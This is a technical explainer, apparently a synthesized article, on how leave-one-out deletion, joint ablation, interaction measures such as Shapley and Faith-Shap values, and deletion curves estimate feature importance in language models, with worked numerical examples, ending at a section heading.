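# Leave-one-out deletion and higher-order ablation as measures of feature importance in language models

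## What deletion scores measure

Deletion scores are a common way to estimate how much one part of an input or model contributes to a language model's output. A researcher removes the part, runs the model again and records how much the output changes. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) erased words, phrases and hidden units and measured their importance by the change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) count 26 explanation methods based on removal. They define each method by three choices: how it removes a feature, which model behaviour it records and how it summarises the results. The simplest summary comes from removing one feature at a time. Removing features in groups requires more runs of the model and can lead to the opposite conclusion about the same feature.

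### A prompt, its features and its score

*Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang et al., 2023) uses the prompt "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer. His personal interests include" and the continuation "playing golf, hiking, and cooking". A feature is whatever the researcher removes as one unit. This example has five features: the name, the city, the state, the occupation and the pronoun. A feature can be as small as a single token (a word or word fragment, as the model reads text), but changing "Palm" alone would probably result in a city that does not exist in Florida.

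A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The score in this example is the log-probability of the continuation, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. It is never above zero, and a fall of 0.69 means the continuation has become half as likely. Other common scores are accuracy and the logit, which is the raw number the model computes for a token before turning it into a probability. On a single prompt, accuracy only records whether the answer is right or wrong. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) point out in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* that each feature therefore comes out as either critical or totally irrelevant.

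Write N for the set of all features and v(S) for the score when only the features in a set S stay in place. The original prompt then has the score v(N). The leave-one-out score of feature i is the drop when i goes and everything else stays:

LOO(i) = v(N) − v(N without i)

A negative value means that the answer became more likely once the feature was gone. The joint drop applies the same subtraction to a group:

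J(i, j) = v(N) − v(N without i and j)

The pairwise interaction at the full input is the gap between the two separate drops and the joint one:

I(i, j) = LOO(i) + LOO(j) − J(i, j)

Some invented numbers for Dave's city and state show how this works. Suppose the continuation scores −6.0 with the prompt intact, −6.2 without the city, −6.3 without the state and −8.0 without either. The leave-one-out scores are 0.2 and 0.3, the joint drop is 2.0, and the interaction is −1.5. Either place name does most of the work of both. (Some authors subtract the other way round, so the same situation gets a positive number in their papers.)

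A negative interaction of this kind indicates redundancy. Several features can each do the same job, so removing all of them changes the output much more than removing any one. MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris give a thought experiment in their post *Attributing to interactions with GCPD and GWPD*, in which a classifier decides whether a long sentence is in French. If any one word is replaced with an English one, the classifier will still answer "French" with very high probability, but replacing all the words changes the answer. Every leave-one-out score is therefore close to zero, even though the words are the classifier's only evidence.

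In the reverse case, complementarity, the features work only together, so removing any one lowers the output as much as removing all of them. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the product of three inputs, 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, as an example. Setting any one input to zero makes the output zero, so each input has a leave-one-out score of 24. The three scores sum to 72, three times the original output.

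### What researchers remove, and how

The same definitions apply inside a model. Most language models are transformers. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes the standard picture of a transformer, in which a shared channel called the residual stream runs through the layers, and each component reads from it and adds its output back. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, for instance by copying a name from earlier in the sentence to the place where the model has to predict the next word. The other main components, MLP blocks, process each position separately, and each block consists of many thousands of neurons. Scoring individual neurons therefore involves far more units than scoring heads and MLP blocks. The models that Li and Subramani studied have between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, but between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons.

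A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train to rewrite a model's internal activity as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call these learned directions "features", and many of them respond to something a person can name, such as a particular first name. To ablate, or remove, a feature, a researcher subtracts that direction's contribution from the activity and then continues the model's computation.

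Removing a feature always means replacing it with something, even if only an empty space. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that a feature's importance is meaningful only relative to the altered input. They compare five ways of removing words from a text. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) sets out six ways of removing components inside a model.

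| Removal operation | What the model gets instead |
| --- | --- |
| Deletion | A shorter text, with the gap closed up |
| Mask token | A placeholder that stands for a hidden word |
| Zero embedding | A vector of zeros where the word's vector was |
| Attention mask | The same text, with attention to the word set to zero |
| Marginalising | The average prediction over many possible replacements |
| Substitution | A chosen alternative, such as Seattle for Palm Coast |
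| Zero ablation | Zero as the component's output |
| Mean ablation | The component's average output over a dataset |
| Resample ablation | Its output on another input, drawn at random |
| Counterfactual ablation | Its output on a neutral input matched to this one |
| Counterfactual mean ablation | Its average output over such neutral inputs |
| Optimal ablation | A constant, tuned to do the least damage |

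The score v(S) therefore depends on the removal operation as well as on S. To avoid relying on one operation, some researchers average over several. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) reports averages over deletion, mask tokens and attention masks.

### Two meanings of "first-order"

"First-order" has two unrelated meanings in the literature. One, used in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), is the effect of removing one component alone, whereas second-order effects appear only when two components are removed together. Higher-order ablation, in this sense, removes two or more features at once to find effects that single removals do not show.

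The other meaning comes from calculus. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, score a neuron by its "first-order influence", and they compute this without removing anything. Let h be the neuron's activation and let the gradient be the slope of the score with respect to h. A first-order Taylor expansion treats the score as a straight line with that slope, so the predicted drop from setting h to zero is

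h × gradient

and Shilov and colleagues take its absolute value. The attraction is cost. Exact leave-one-out scores for n features take n + 1 runs of the model, whereas one forward and one backward pass give the gradient for every neuron at once.

A gradient can misestimate the effect of removing one input even when the single-removal effects add up correctly, and the reverse can also happen. For example, if the score is x² + y², both inputs are 1, and removal sets an input to zero, then removing one input lowers the score by 1 and removing both lowers it by 2. The inputs don't interact, yet the gradient estimate (gradient times input) is 2 for each, twice the true drop. In the product 2 × 3 × 4, the gradient estimate for each input is 24, which is the correct leave-one-out score, but these scores sum to 72, while removing all three inputs lowers the product by only 24. A better gradient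 method would fix the first error but not the second.

In real transformers, the straight-line assumption is known to fail at the softmax, the function that turns an attention head's scores into weights that add up to one. You et al. argue that when the scores are large but similar, the weights look flat and the local slope is a poor guide to what would happen if an input were removed entirely. Shilov et al. therefore use gradients only to select candidate neurons, then ablate those neurons to measure the effect.

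### Three questions about consistency

Whether single and joint deletion are "consistent" is really three questions, and the evidence answers them differently.

Different measures of importance can rank the same components differently. Li and Subramani compared two fast methods for estimating how much each component matters, both of which multiply a change in activation by a gradient or a gradient-like signal. On the same example, the two sets of scores had a mean rank correlation of 0.36, where 1 would mean an identical order. The methods' top-scoring components for the same task overlapped by 0.23 (the number shared, divided by the number chosen by at least one method). When one of the methods was applied to two different tasks, the overlap was 0.56, so changing the method altered the selection more than changing the task did. Because both methods are approximations, comparing them cannot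 show which is closer to the effect of actually removing a component, or how either relates to removing components in groups.

The drops from deleting components separately may not add up to the drop from deleting them together. Gong and colleagues show this in GPT-2 small, an early and much-studied language model. The prompt is "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the right answer is "Mary", and the score is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Three attention heads, known as name movers, help produce the answer. Removing all three changes the score by only 0.28 from its original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate, an effect researchers call self-repair. Removing the three heads and their eight backups together lowers the score 1.9 times as much as the separate removals combined.

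Some results only look like such a failure. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports ablating sparse autoencoder features that respond to particular names, on the same kind of prompt. Ablating one feature lowered the margin by an average of 0.67 logits on prompts with that feature's name as the answer. Ablating fifteen at once still left the model correct on 98% of prompts, which the paper attributes to redundant pathways. That may be right, but accuracy changes only when the margin crosses zero. Single features also had almost no effect on prompts with other names, so most of the fifteen ablations probably had little effect on any one prompt. A test for redundancy would compare the single and joint drops in the margin on the same prompts.

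MacLeod and colleagues suggest comparing the sum of the single drops with the joint drop as a low-compute check for interactions, but warn that a match may only mean that the interactions cancel. Suppose the score gains one point if feature A or B is present, and another if C and D are both present, so the full score is 2. Removing A or B alone doesn't change the score, while removing C or D alone lowers it by 1. The single drops therefore sum to 2, which equals the drop from removing all four features, even though A interacts with B and C interacts with D.

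| Features removed | Sum of single drops | Actual joint drop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All four | 2 | 2 |
| A and C | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 |
| C and D | 2 | 1 |

The totals match for the full set but not for two of the pairs. Leave-one-out ranks C and D highest, but the Shapley value, which averages a feature's contribution over all orders in which features could be added, is 0.5 for all four.

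The most demanding question is whether single drops predict the effect of removing an arbitrary group. An importance measure is called faithful if it predicts how the score changes under removals it was not computed from. In *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) test for this by checking predictions against fresh ablations. They also describe a prompt on which single-feature scores were misleading, a version of the trolley problem without the moral dilemma that GPT-4o mini answered correctly only 8% of the time. A standard attribution method attributed the failures to the individual occurrences of "trolley", but replacing that word with "tram" or "streetcar" had little effect. When the researchers replaced both occurrences along with "pulling" and "lever", the failure rate fell almost to zero.

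### When a single deletion shows nothing

People who run deletion experiments often want to conclude that some part does not matter, so they can cut it from a prompt, prune it from a model or leave it out of an explanation. Shilov and colleagues show how this conclusion can be wrong in Llama-3.1-8B. They found six neurons that make the model favour words beginning with a vowel after "an". They switched off nearly all the other MLP neurons in the same six layers, then tried all 64 on/off combinations of the six on 100 prompts. For each combination, they measured the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities and those of the untouched model, which is zero when the two match and grows as they diverge.

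With all six neurons intact, the average divergence was 0.06. Removing any one of them left it between 0.06 and 0.07. Removing a particular pair raised it to 0.65, also removing a third neuron raised it to 2.20, and removing all six raised it to 4.56. Someone who tested the neurons by removing them one at a time from the full group would have dismissed all six, including the one that did the most on its own.

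The pattern is not universal. In another group, which copies words from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. A small drop from a single deletion is ambiguous, but a large one is informative on its own, provided that the removal operation did not cause it by putting the model in an abnormal state.

Strictly, a token is irrelevant only if masking it changes nothing, regardless of which other tokens are also masked. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky take this condition from game theory, where a participant who meets it is called a "null player". Leave-one-out deletion tests the condition only in the setting where all other tokens are present. A full test would cover 16 settings for each of Dave's five features, and 524,288 for each word in a twenty-word French sentence.

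Single-removal data cannot always distinguish a dormant backup from a truly idle component, however carefully the data are analyzed. Gong and colleagues prove that the two can match on every measurement taken from one component at a time in the intact model, including activation, gradient and the effect of removal. Removing the backup harms performance only after the main component is gone.

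## When single and joint deletions must agree

Single deletions are guaranteed to predict joint ones only when each feature adds a fixed amount to the score, whatever other features are present. We can see why, and how large the error is otherwise, by writing the score as the sum of a baseline, a term for each feature, a term for each pair, and so on up to a term for all the features together. Every score function on a finite set of features can be written this way, however complicated the model.

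### The score as a sum of terms

Write m(T) for the term that belongs to a set T. It is what the features in T add to the score together, beyond what the smaller combinations within T already add. The score of any set S is the sum of the terms inside it:

v(S) = Σ m(T), over all subsets T of S

Working backwards from measured scores to a term means alternately adding and subtracting:

m(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |R|) × v(R), over all subsets R of T

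Here |T| is the number of features in T. Mathematicians call this the Möbius transform, and Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, use it to define and compare measures of importance. (Fourier coefficients are another exact way to write the same scores.)

For Dave's city and state, the baseline term is the score without either name, −8.0. Adding only the city raises the score to −6.3, so the city's term is 1.7. The state's term, calculated the same way, is 1.8. Adding both names raises the score by only 2.0, which is 1.5 less than the sum of their separate terms, 3.5, so the pair's term is −1.5.

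Removing feature i wipes out every term whose set contains i and leaves the others alone. The leave-one-out score is therefore

LOO(i) = Σ m(T), over all T containing i

which for the city is 1.7 − 1.5 = 0.2, as before.

The Shapley value, which averages over all orders of adding the features, gives the same terms different weights. The term m(T) enters the score when the last member of T arrives. Each member is equally likely to be last, so on average each gets an equal share:

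Shapley(i) = Σ m(T) / |T|, over all T containing i

The Banzhaf value, also from game theory, averages a feature's contribution over all possible sets of the other features, as if a coin toss decided whether each of them stayed. The term m(T) counts only if all the other members of T survive their tosses:

Banzhaf(i) = Σ m(T) / 2^(|T| − 1), over all T containing i

*Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (Moehle, Boyd and Ang, 2021) describes a fourth measure, one-at-a-time attribution, which adds each feature alone to an otherwise empty input and so counts only the feature's own term. All four measures treat these single-feature terms identically and differ only in how much of each interaction they assign to each feature involved.

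| Measure | Share of a pair's term | Share of a three-way term | Share of a ten-way term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/10 |
| Banzhaf | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/512 |
| One-at-a-time | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### The gap between single and joint drops

Now remove a whole group G. Every term that has at least one member in G disappears, and it disappears once:

J(G) = Σ m(T), over all T that share a member with G

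Adding up the single drops counts the same term once for each of its members in G. If |T∩G| is the number of members that T and G share, the summed single drops exceed the joint drop by

Σ (|T∩G| − 1) × m(T), over all T that share at least two members with G

When G is a pair, this is the sum of all terms that contain both features, which is the pairwise interaction at the full input, I(i, j).

For one particular group, the gap can be zero because positive and negative terms cancel, as the pair terms of −1 and +1 did in the earlier example with "A or B" and "C and D". For the gap to be zero for every group, there can be no interactions. If the single drops always add up to the joint drop, the score after any deletion is v(N) minus a fixed amount for each missing feature, and a function of that form has only a baseline and single-feature terms. Moehle and colleagues call this the additive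 case and treat attribution there as trivial, since all four measures in the table give the same result.

Checking every pair is not enough to establish additivity. Suppose three sentences in a prompt state the same fact, and the score is 1 if at least one of them remains and 0 otherwise. Removing any one or two leaves the score unchanged, so the single deletions correctly predict the effect of deleting any pair. Removing all three lowers the score by 1. In the expansion, each sentence has a term of 1, each pair −1 and the triple +1. The effect of deleting two sentences together differs from the sum of their separate effects only by the terms that contain both, and these are the pair's −1 and the triple's +1, which cancel. With ten copies of the fact, the score would change only if all ten were removed.

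Under diminishing returns, a weaker condition than additivity, the sum of the single drops is a lower bound on the joint drop. Diminishing returns means that a feature never adds more when more of the others are present. If the members of G are removed one at a time, the first removal causes a drop equal to that feature's leave-one-out score. Each later removal causes a drop at least as large as that feature's own leave-one-out score, because fewer features remain. If returns are increasing instead, the sum is an upper bound. The single drops alone don't determine which case applies.

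### OR and AND

With two features, the purest form of redundancy is an OR, where either feature is enough for a score of 1, and the purest form of complementarity is an AND, where the score is 1 only if both are present. The OR has a term of 1 for each feature and a term of −1 for the pair. The AND has only one term, which is 1 for the pair.

| | OR | AND |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave-one-out score of each feature | 0 | 1 |
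| One-at-a-time score of each feature | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each feature | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Banzhaf value of each feature | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Drop from removing both | 1 | 1 |
| Summed single drops minus joint drop | −1 | +1 |

Moehle and colleagues use the OR case to show that leave-one-out scores assign too little credit and one-at-a-time scores too much. Adding the features in a fixed order gives the right total but assigns all the credit to the first feature. The Shapley value also gives the right total and treats the features equally, but it is the same for the OR and the AND, so it can't show whether losing one feature does no harm or removes the whole effect. Leave-one-out and one-at-a-time scores together can show this, at least with two features, and they require about two runs of the model per feature.

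Even the sign of a feature's importance can depend on the measure. Moehle and colleagues give an example from finance, where the features are optional parts of an investment process and the score comes from a simulated rerun. The return is 5 with neither of two features, 12 with only the first, 8 with only the second and 11 with both. The second feature's one-at-a-time score is 3, because adding it to the bare process raises the return from 5 to 8. Its leave-one-out score is −1, because removing it from the full process raises the return from 11 to 12. Its Shapley value, the average of these two scores, is 1.

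### When the rankings reverse

Suppose a prompt contains three sentences, a, b and c. Either a or b alone raises the log-probability of the answer by 3, having both adds nothing more, and c always adds 1. The terms are 3 for a, 3 for b, −3 for the pair a and b, and 1 for c.

| | a | b | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave-one-out score | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

Leave-one-out identifies c as the only sentence that matters, while the Shapley value ranks it last. Removing a and b together lowers the answer's log-probability by 3 nats, which makes the answer about 20 times less likely.

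Which ranking is better depends on how many sentences must be deleted. For one sentence, leave-one-out selects a or b, and deleting either leaves the answer's probability unchanged, whereas the Shapley value selects c, and deleting it makes the answer 2.7 times less likely. For two sentences, leave-one-out selects a and b, the pair whose deletion reduces the answer's probability most. The Shapley ranking selects c and one of the others. Deleting those two makes the answer only 2.7 times less likely, and no other pair reduces its probability less.

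### The scale of the score

Whether two features interact also depends on the units of the score. Consider a model choosing between two answers, and let the margin be the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one. The probability of the right answer is then

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−margin))

Suppose each of two features adds 3 to the margin, which is 0 without them. In logits, deleting either feature lowers the margin by 3 and deleting both lowers it by 6, so there is no interaction. The probability is 0.998 with both features, 0.953 with one and 0.50 with neither. Each single deletion therefore lowers the probability by only about 0.045, while the joint deletion lowers it by about 0.50, so a researcher who recorded probabilities would report strong redundancy.

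The same two features can look complementary if the model starts out favouring the wrong answer.

| Margin without the features | Each single drop in p | Joint drop in p | Interaction in p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.045 | 0.50 | −0.41 |
| −3 | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0 |
| −6 | 0.45 | 0.50 | +0.41 |

The right scale depends on the question. For predicting how often the model will give the right answer after a deletion, the redundancy in the first row is real, because either feature alone keeps the model almost certain. But that redundancy is weak evidence about whether the model computes the same thing twice. The logit margin is the more natural choice for studying that, because evidence that simply adds up inside the model also adds up in the score.

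On a single prompt, leave-one-out ranks features by how low the score is after each removal, so its ranking stays the same under any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores. This is an advantage over Shapley values, whose ranking can change. In the example with a, b and c, suppose the log-probability of the answer is −1 with all three sentences and −5 with none. If the score is probability instead, the Shapley values are about 0.10, 0.10 and 0.16, so c now ranks first and the disagreement with leave-one-out disappears. Leave-one-out loses this advantage when results are averaged over many prompts, because rescaling changes how much weight each prompt gets.

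### Measures of interaction also disagree

There are several ways to measure interactions directly, and they can give different results. For example, an AND of three features has a score of 1 only if all three are present. At the full input, every pair has an interaction of 1. But any pair has an interaction of 0 when the third feature is absent, because the score is then 0 whether or not the other two are present.

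The Shapley interaction index averages the pair's interaction over different sets of other features, and here it gives 1/2. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) proposes an alternative that gives 1/3. The user chooses the largest size of set to report, such as pairs. Each smaller set keeps its own Möbius term, and each term for a larger set is divided equally among the sets of the chosen size that it contains. A three-way term contains three pairs, so each pair gets a third of it.

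Dhamdhere and colleagues wanted the reported values to add up to the total change in score, v(N) − v(∅), where ∅ is the empty set. For an AND of n features, the pairwise values they define add up to 1, while those of the Shapley interaction index add up to n/2. For ten features that total is 5, even though the score never exceeds 1.

Averaging can also hide an interaction completely. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider a majority vote, in which the score is 1 if at least half the features are present, so with three features it takes two. If the third feature is absent, the score is 1 only when both of the others are present, so their interaction is +1. If the third is present, either of the others is enough, so their interaction is −1. The Shapley interaction index averages these to zero for every pair, while the Shapley-Taylor index gives 1/3. Dhamdhere and colleagues regard the zero as a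 defect. It could also be a fair average of two opposite effects, but then a single number per pair is a poor summary, whichever index produces it.

Tsai and colleagues object that Shapley-Taylor computes its values for small sets from a nearly empty input. Their example is a team of eleven people on a task that needs at least two. Each person contributes 1, but every pair loses 0.1 through lack of cooperation, so the full team produces 5.5. The leave-one-out values in this table follow from the same payoff function.

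| Measure | Each person | Each pair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave-one-out, and interaction at the full input | 0 | −0.1 |
| Shapley value and Shapley interaction index | 0.5 | 0 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | 0 | 0.1 |
| Faith-Shap | 0.95 | −0.091 |

The Shapley-Taylor value for each person is zero because one person alone achieves nothing. The leave-one-out score is zero because the eleventh person contributes 1 but also creates ten new pairs that lose 0.1 each, which cancels the gain. The pairwise values are negative, zero or positive depending on the measure, even though the function is known exactly.

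Tsai and colleagues propose Faith-Shap, an index that assigns values to single features and small groups so that, for any set S, the values inside S add up as closely as possible to v(S). The values minimize the squared error over all sets, with more weight on very small and very large ones, and must fit the empty set and the full set exactly. If the user allows only single features, the result is the Shapley value. For larger groups, Tsai and colleagues prove that only one such fit satisfies natural extensions of the conditions that define the Shapley value.

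For the three-way AND with pairs allowed, Faith-Shap gives 1/2 to each pair and −1/6 to each single feature. These values sum to a predicted score of 1/6 when two features are present and −1/6 when one is, but the true score is 0 in both cases. The Shapley-Taylor values predict 1/3 and 0. Over the six partial inputs, the squared errors add up to 1/6 for Faith-Shap and 1/3 for Shapley-Taylor. However, Faith-Shap gives negative values to features that never lower the score. Dhamdhere and colleagues had already criticised the Shapley interaction index for giving single-feature effects the wrong sign.

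Tsai and colleagues also applied the method to BERT, an earlier language model, which they used to classify film reviews as positive or negative. In "I have Never forgot this movie", "Never" and "forgot" each had a negative value, but their interaction was strongly positive at 0.818. A list of single-word scores would show both words as evidence of a negative review and omit their interaction.

### Is leave-one-out a poor Shapley value or an answer to another question?

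Ethayarajh and Jurafsky claim to prove that leave-one-out values cannot be Shapley values, except in a degenerate case where a feature contributes only when it is added to all the others. Their proof splits the Shapley value into two parts. Feature i comes last in one out of every n orderings, and its contribution in those orderings is its leave-one-out score. The rest of the Shapley value comes from orderings in which it appears earlier. They conclude that the two values must differ if this second part isn't zero.

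The conclusion is too strong, because the second part can be exactly large enough to make the two values equal, and in the additive case it always is. The paper itself contains such a case. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky prove that attention flow, a measure of how much signal passes through each token, is a Shapley value when the score is the total flow through a layer. In their construction, blocking a token lowers the total by that token's own flow no matter which other tokens are blocked, so its leave-one-out score is also its Shapley value.

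The Möbius terms give the correct condition. The leave-one-out score minus the Shapley value is

Σ (1 − 1/|T|) × m(T), over all T containing i

so the two are equal when this sum is zero. That can happen by coincidence even when features interact. Suppose three interchangeable features score 3 with one present, 4 with two and 6 with all three. The leave-one-out score of each is 2 and so is its Shapley value, yet removing two of them costs 3 rather than 4. Agreement between the two measures is no proof that single deletions predict joint ones.

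Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's example of redundancy is more persuasive than their proof. If two representations play the same critical role and the model needs only one of them, leave-one-out gives both a value of zero, while the Shapley value gives them equal positive credit. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky take this as a reason to prefer the Shapley value.

The same example also supports the opposite conclusion. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (You, 2026) considers two identical models that each score 1 alone and score no higher together. Each has a Shapley value of 1/2, although an operator could switch off either one without loss. The paper argues that Shapley values are designed for sharing rewards fairly, not for finding what can be removed. In a small simulation with a dominant model, a clone of it and a niche specialist, the clone received a high Shapley value and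 the specialist a low one, even though the other models could not reproduce what the specialist did.

That study concerns whole models rather than parts of a prompt, and it doesn't recommend leave-one-out. It proposes measuring how much of a model's behaviour no mixture of the other models can reproduce. The argument also applies to words and sentences in a prompt, where a positive Shapley value doesn't mean that the feature is necessary for the model's output.

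Whether importance scores need to add up depends on how they are used. Moehle and colleagues list four desirable properties of an attribution method, and leave-one-out has three of them: the right baseline, equal treatment of equal features, and a score that never falls when a feature's contributions rise. It lacks the fourth, which is that the scores and the baseline sum to the full result. That property is needed for dividing a bonus among colleagues, but not for deciding whether a prompt needs a particular sentence, where a score of zero for a duplicate is correct.

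The score is zero only while the other copy stays, so an operator can switch off either of the identical models, but not both. A simple remedy is to remove one feature and then measure the rest again. In the example with a, b and c, the score of b rises from 0 to 3 once a is removed. You also discusses pruning models one by one, according to how each removal affects the uniqueness of those that remain. This takes more runs and still doesn't guarantee the best group to remove, since the first choice may rule out a better combination.

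### Interactions under resample ablation

Under resample ablation, the replacement is random, so v(S) is an average over many draws. When two features are removed, both replacements can come from the same other input, or each can come from a different one. *Generalized Wick Decompositions* (MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris, 2023) uses the difference between the two resulting averages as a measure of interaction.

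Let f(x, y) be the score for two features with values x and y. The generalized covariance is

K = average f with x and y drawn together − average f with x and y drawn separately

K is the ordinary covariance of x and y if f multiplies them, and zero if f adds them, however strongly they are correlated. K is the two-feature case of the generalized cumulant decomposition, which splits the average score over a dataset into one term for each way of dividing the features into groups that are drawn together. This gives 2 terms for two features, 5 for three and 15 for four.

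Because K is an average over a dataset, it doesn't describe any particular input. For that, MacLeod and colleagues define the generalized Wick product. Write A for the average of f with both features drawn together and B for the average with both drawn separately. Let f(x, ·) be the average when x stays and y is resampled, and f(·, y) the reverse. The decomposition is then

f(x, y) = A + [f(x, ·) − B] + [f(·, y) − B] + W

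The first bracket measures how much x matters when y is typical, and the second measures how much y matters when x is typical. W, the Wick product, is the remainder. It is zero for every input if f is a sum of separate contributions from x and y, and its average over the dataset is always zero.

A two-word version of the French classifier shows how this differs from ordinary deletion. Suppose f is 1 if at least one word is French and 0 otherwise. Half the texts in the dataset are entirely French and half entirely English, and the current text is French. Resampling one word never changes f, so both leave-one-out scores are zero. Resampling both words lowers f on average by 1/2 if the replacements come from the same text, but only by 1/4 if they come from different texts, because separate draws have two chances of including a French word.

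In this example, A is 1/2, B is 3/4, and each bracket is 1/4. A plus the two brackets equals the actual score of 1, so W is zero. By this measure, the two redundant words don't interact on this text. Their redundancy shows up in K, which is −1/4. W misses it because the baseline A comes from real texts, in which the words always share a language, so A already accounts for both words being French in a French text.

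If the classifier is given one French and one English word, a combination that never occurs in the dataset, the score is still 1, but the brackets are now 1/4 for the French word and −1/4 for the English one, so W is 1/2. This fits one use that MacLeod and colleagues suggest, which is to compute attributions on data that people have checked thoroughly, then look for new interactions when the model runs on unfamiliar data. The joint drop and K are better for checking whether two words back each other up, because W can be zero when the redundancy is complete.

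## Deleting words one at a time and in ranked order

Leave-one-out scores also rank the words. Researchers can test that ranking, or one from any other method, by deleting the words cumulatively in ranked order and recording the model's score after each deletion. This deletion curve shows how far the score drops when words are deleted together, but only for the groups that the ranking produces. For a twenty-word sentence, one curve covers twenty of more than a million possible groups.

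### From a ranking to a curve

The steps are the same for every ranking method:

1. Rank the words by their importance scores.
2. Delete the highest-ranked word and run the model.
3. Delete the next word as well, run the model again, and continue until no words are left.
4. Subtract each recorded score from the original score and average the differences.

Researchers call this average the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. For n words,

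AOPC = (1/n) × Σ J(first k words in the ranking), over k = 1 to n

where J is the joint drop. Deleting the most relevant words first (MoRF) should lower the score quickly, so a good ranking has a high AOPC. Deleting the least relevant first (LeRF) should leave the score almost unchanged for as long as possible, so a good ranking has a low one. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2025), in *Normalized AOPC*, use the common names "comprehensiveness" for the MoRF average and "sufficiency" for the LeRF average. The second name is easy to misread, because a low sufficiency value means that the top-ranked words are enough to sustain the prediction.

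Some papers average the remaining score instead of the drop. High values are then good for LeRF and low values for MoRF, but the gap between the two curves is the same either way.

### Why the guarantee covers only the first deletion

By definition, no other ranking can produce a larger score drop than leave-one-out on the first deletion, as long as the deletion curve uses the same score and removal operation. After the second deletion, the joint drop for words i and j is LOO(i) + LOO(j) − I(i, j), and a leave-one-out ranking leaves out the interaction term I(i, j).

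Edin and colleagues show the effect with a toy model whose input is four words, w, x, y and z. The model adds 0.7 to the score if w and x are both present, and 0.3 if y and z are both present. The leave-one-out scores are therefore 0.7, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3.

| Deletion order | Drop after 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | AOPC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| w, x, y, z (leave-one-out, MoRF) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0.85 |
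| w, y, x, z (best possible MoRF) | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.925 |
| z, y, x, w (leave-one-out, LeRF) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0.65 |
| z, x, y, w (second row reversed) | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.825 |

Deleting x immediately after w has no further effect, because deleting w has already removed the pair's contribution. In the LeRF direction, no ranking does better than the leave-one-out ranking.

If each AND becomes an OR, so that either word of a pair is enough, all four leave-one-out scores are zero. The four words then tie, and the MoRF average ranges from 0.325 to 0.6 depending on how the researcher breaks the tie. The point on the curve after three deletions depends on what the one remaining word contributes alone. A deletion curve therefore starts with a leave-one-out score and ends close to a one-at-a-time score.

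Neither toy model has a ranking that is best in both directions. In the AND version, reversing the best MoRF order gives a LeRF average of at least 0.825, above the optimum of 0.65. In an additive model, by contrast, sorting the words by their fixed contributions is best in both directions.

### Input reduction

Scores shift in the same way in trained models. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) gave a reading-comprehension model the question "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?" They repeatedly deleted the word with the lowest leave-one-out score, recomputing the scores each time. The word "advertisement" had the highest score in the question after the first deletion and the lowest after the second. In an additive model, the remaining words would have kept their scores.

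Feng and colleagues call the full procedure input reduction. It repeatedly deletes the least important word as long as the model's prediction stays the same. It ranks the remaining words again after each deletion, whereas a LeRF curve keeps the original ranking throughout. To save time, they estimated each word's importance from gradients, and they report that this selected the same words as exact deletion. They also used beam search, which follows several promising deletion orders at once, to find the shortest input that kept the prediction.

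The inputs shrank to an average of 2.3 words for reading comprehension, 1.5 for judging whether one sentence follows from another, and 2.3 for answering questions about images. One model reduced "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did", and its confidence in the correct answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91. When crowd workers saw the reduced questions, however, their reading-comprehension score fell from 81 to 32 and their accuracy on the image questions fell from 76% to 41%, on 200 examples per task.

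A ranking can therefore have an excellent LeRF curve even if the words it keeps longest mean nothing to a reader. The ranking may still be correct, since those words do sustain the prediction. Feng and colleagues blame the models' overconfidence, because the models were never trained to be uncertain about fragments. After they fine-tuned the models to give uncertain answers on reduced inputs, the average reduced question in reading comprehension grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words, while accuracy on ordinary inputs barely changed. Part of a deletion curve's shape thus reflects how the model handles unnatural inputs.

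Later researchers used input reduction to diagnose errors. *Adapt or Get Left Behind* (2019) applied it to models that judge sentiment towards a particular target, such as one aspect of a product, without deleting the words that name the target.

### Leave-one-out as a yardstick for attention

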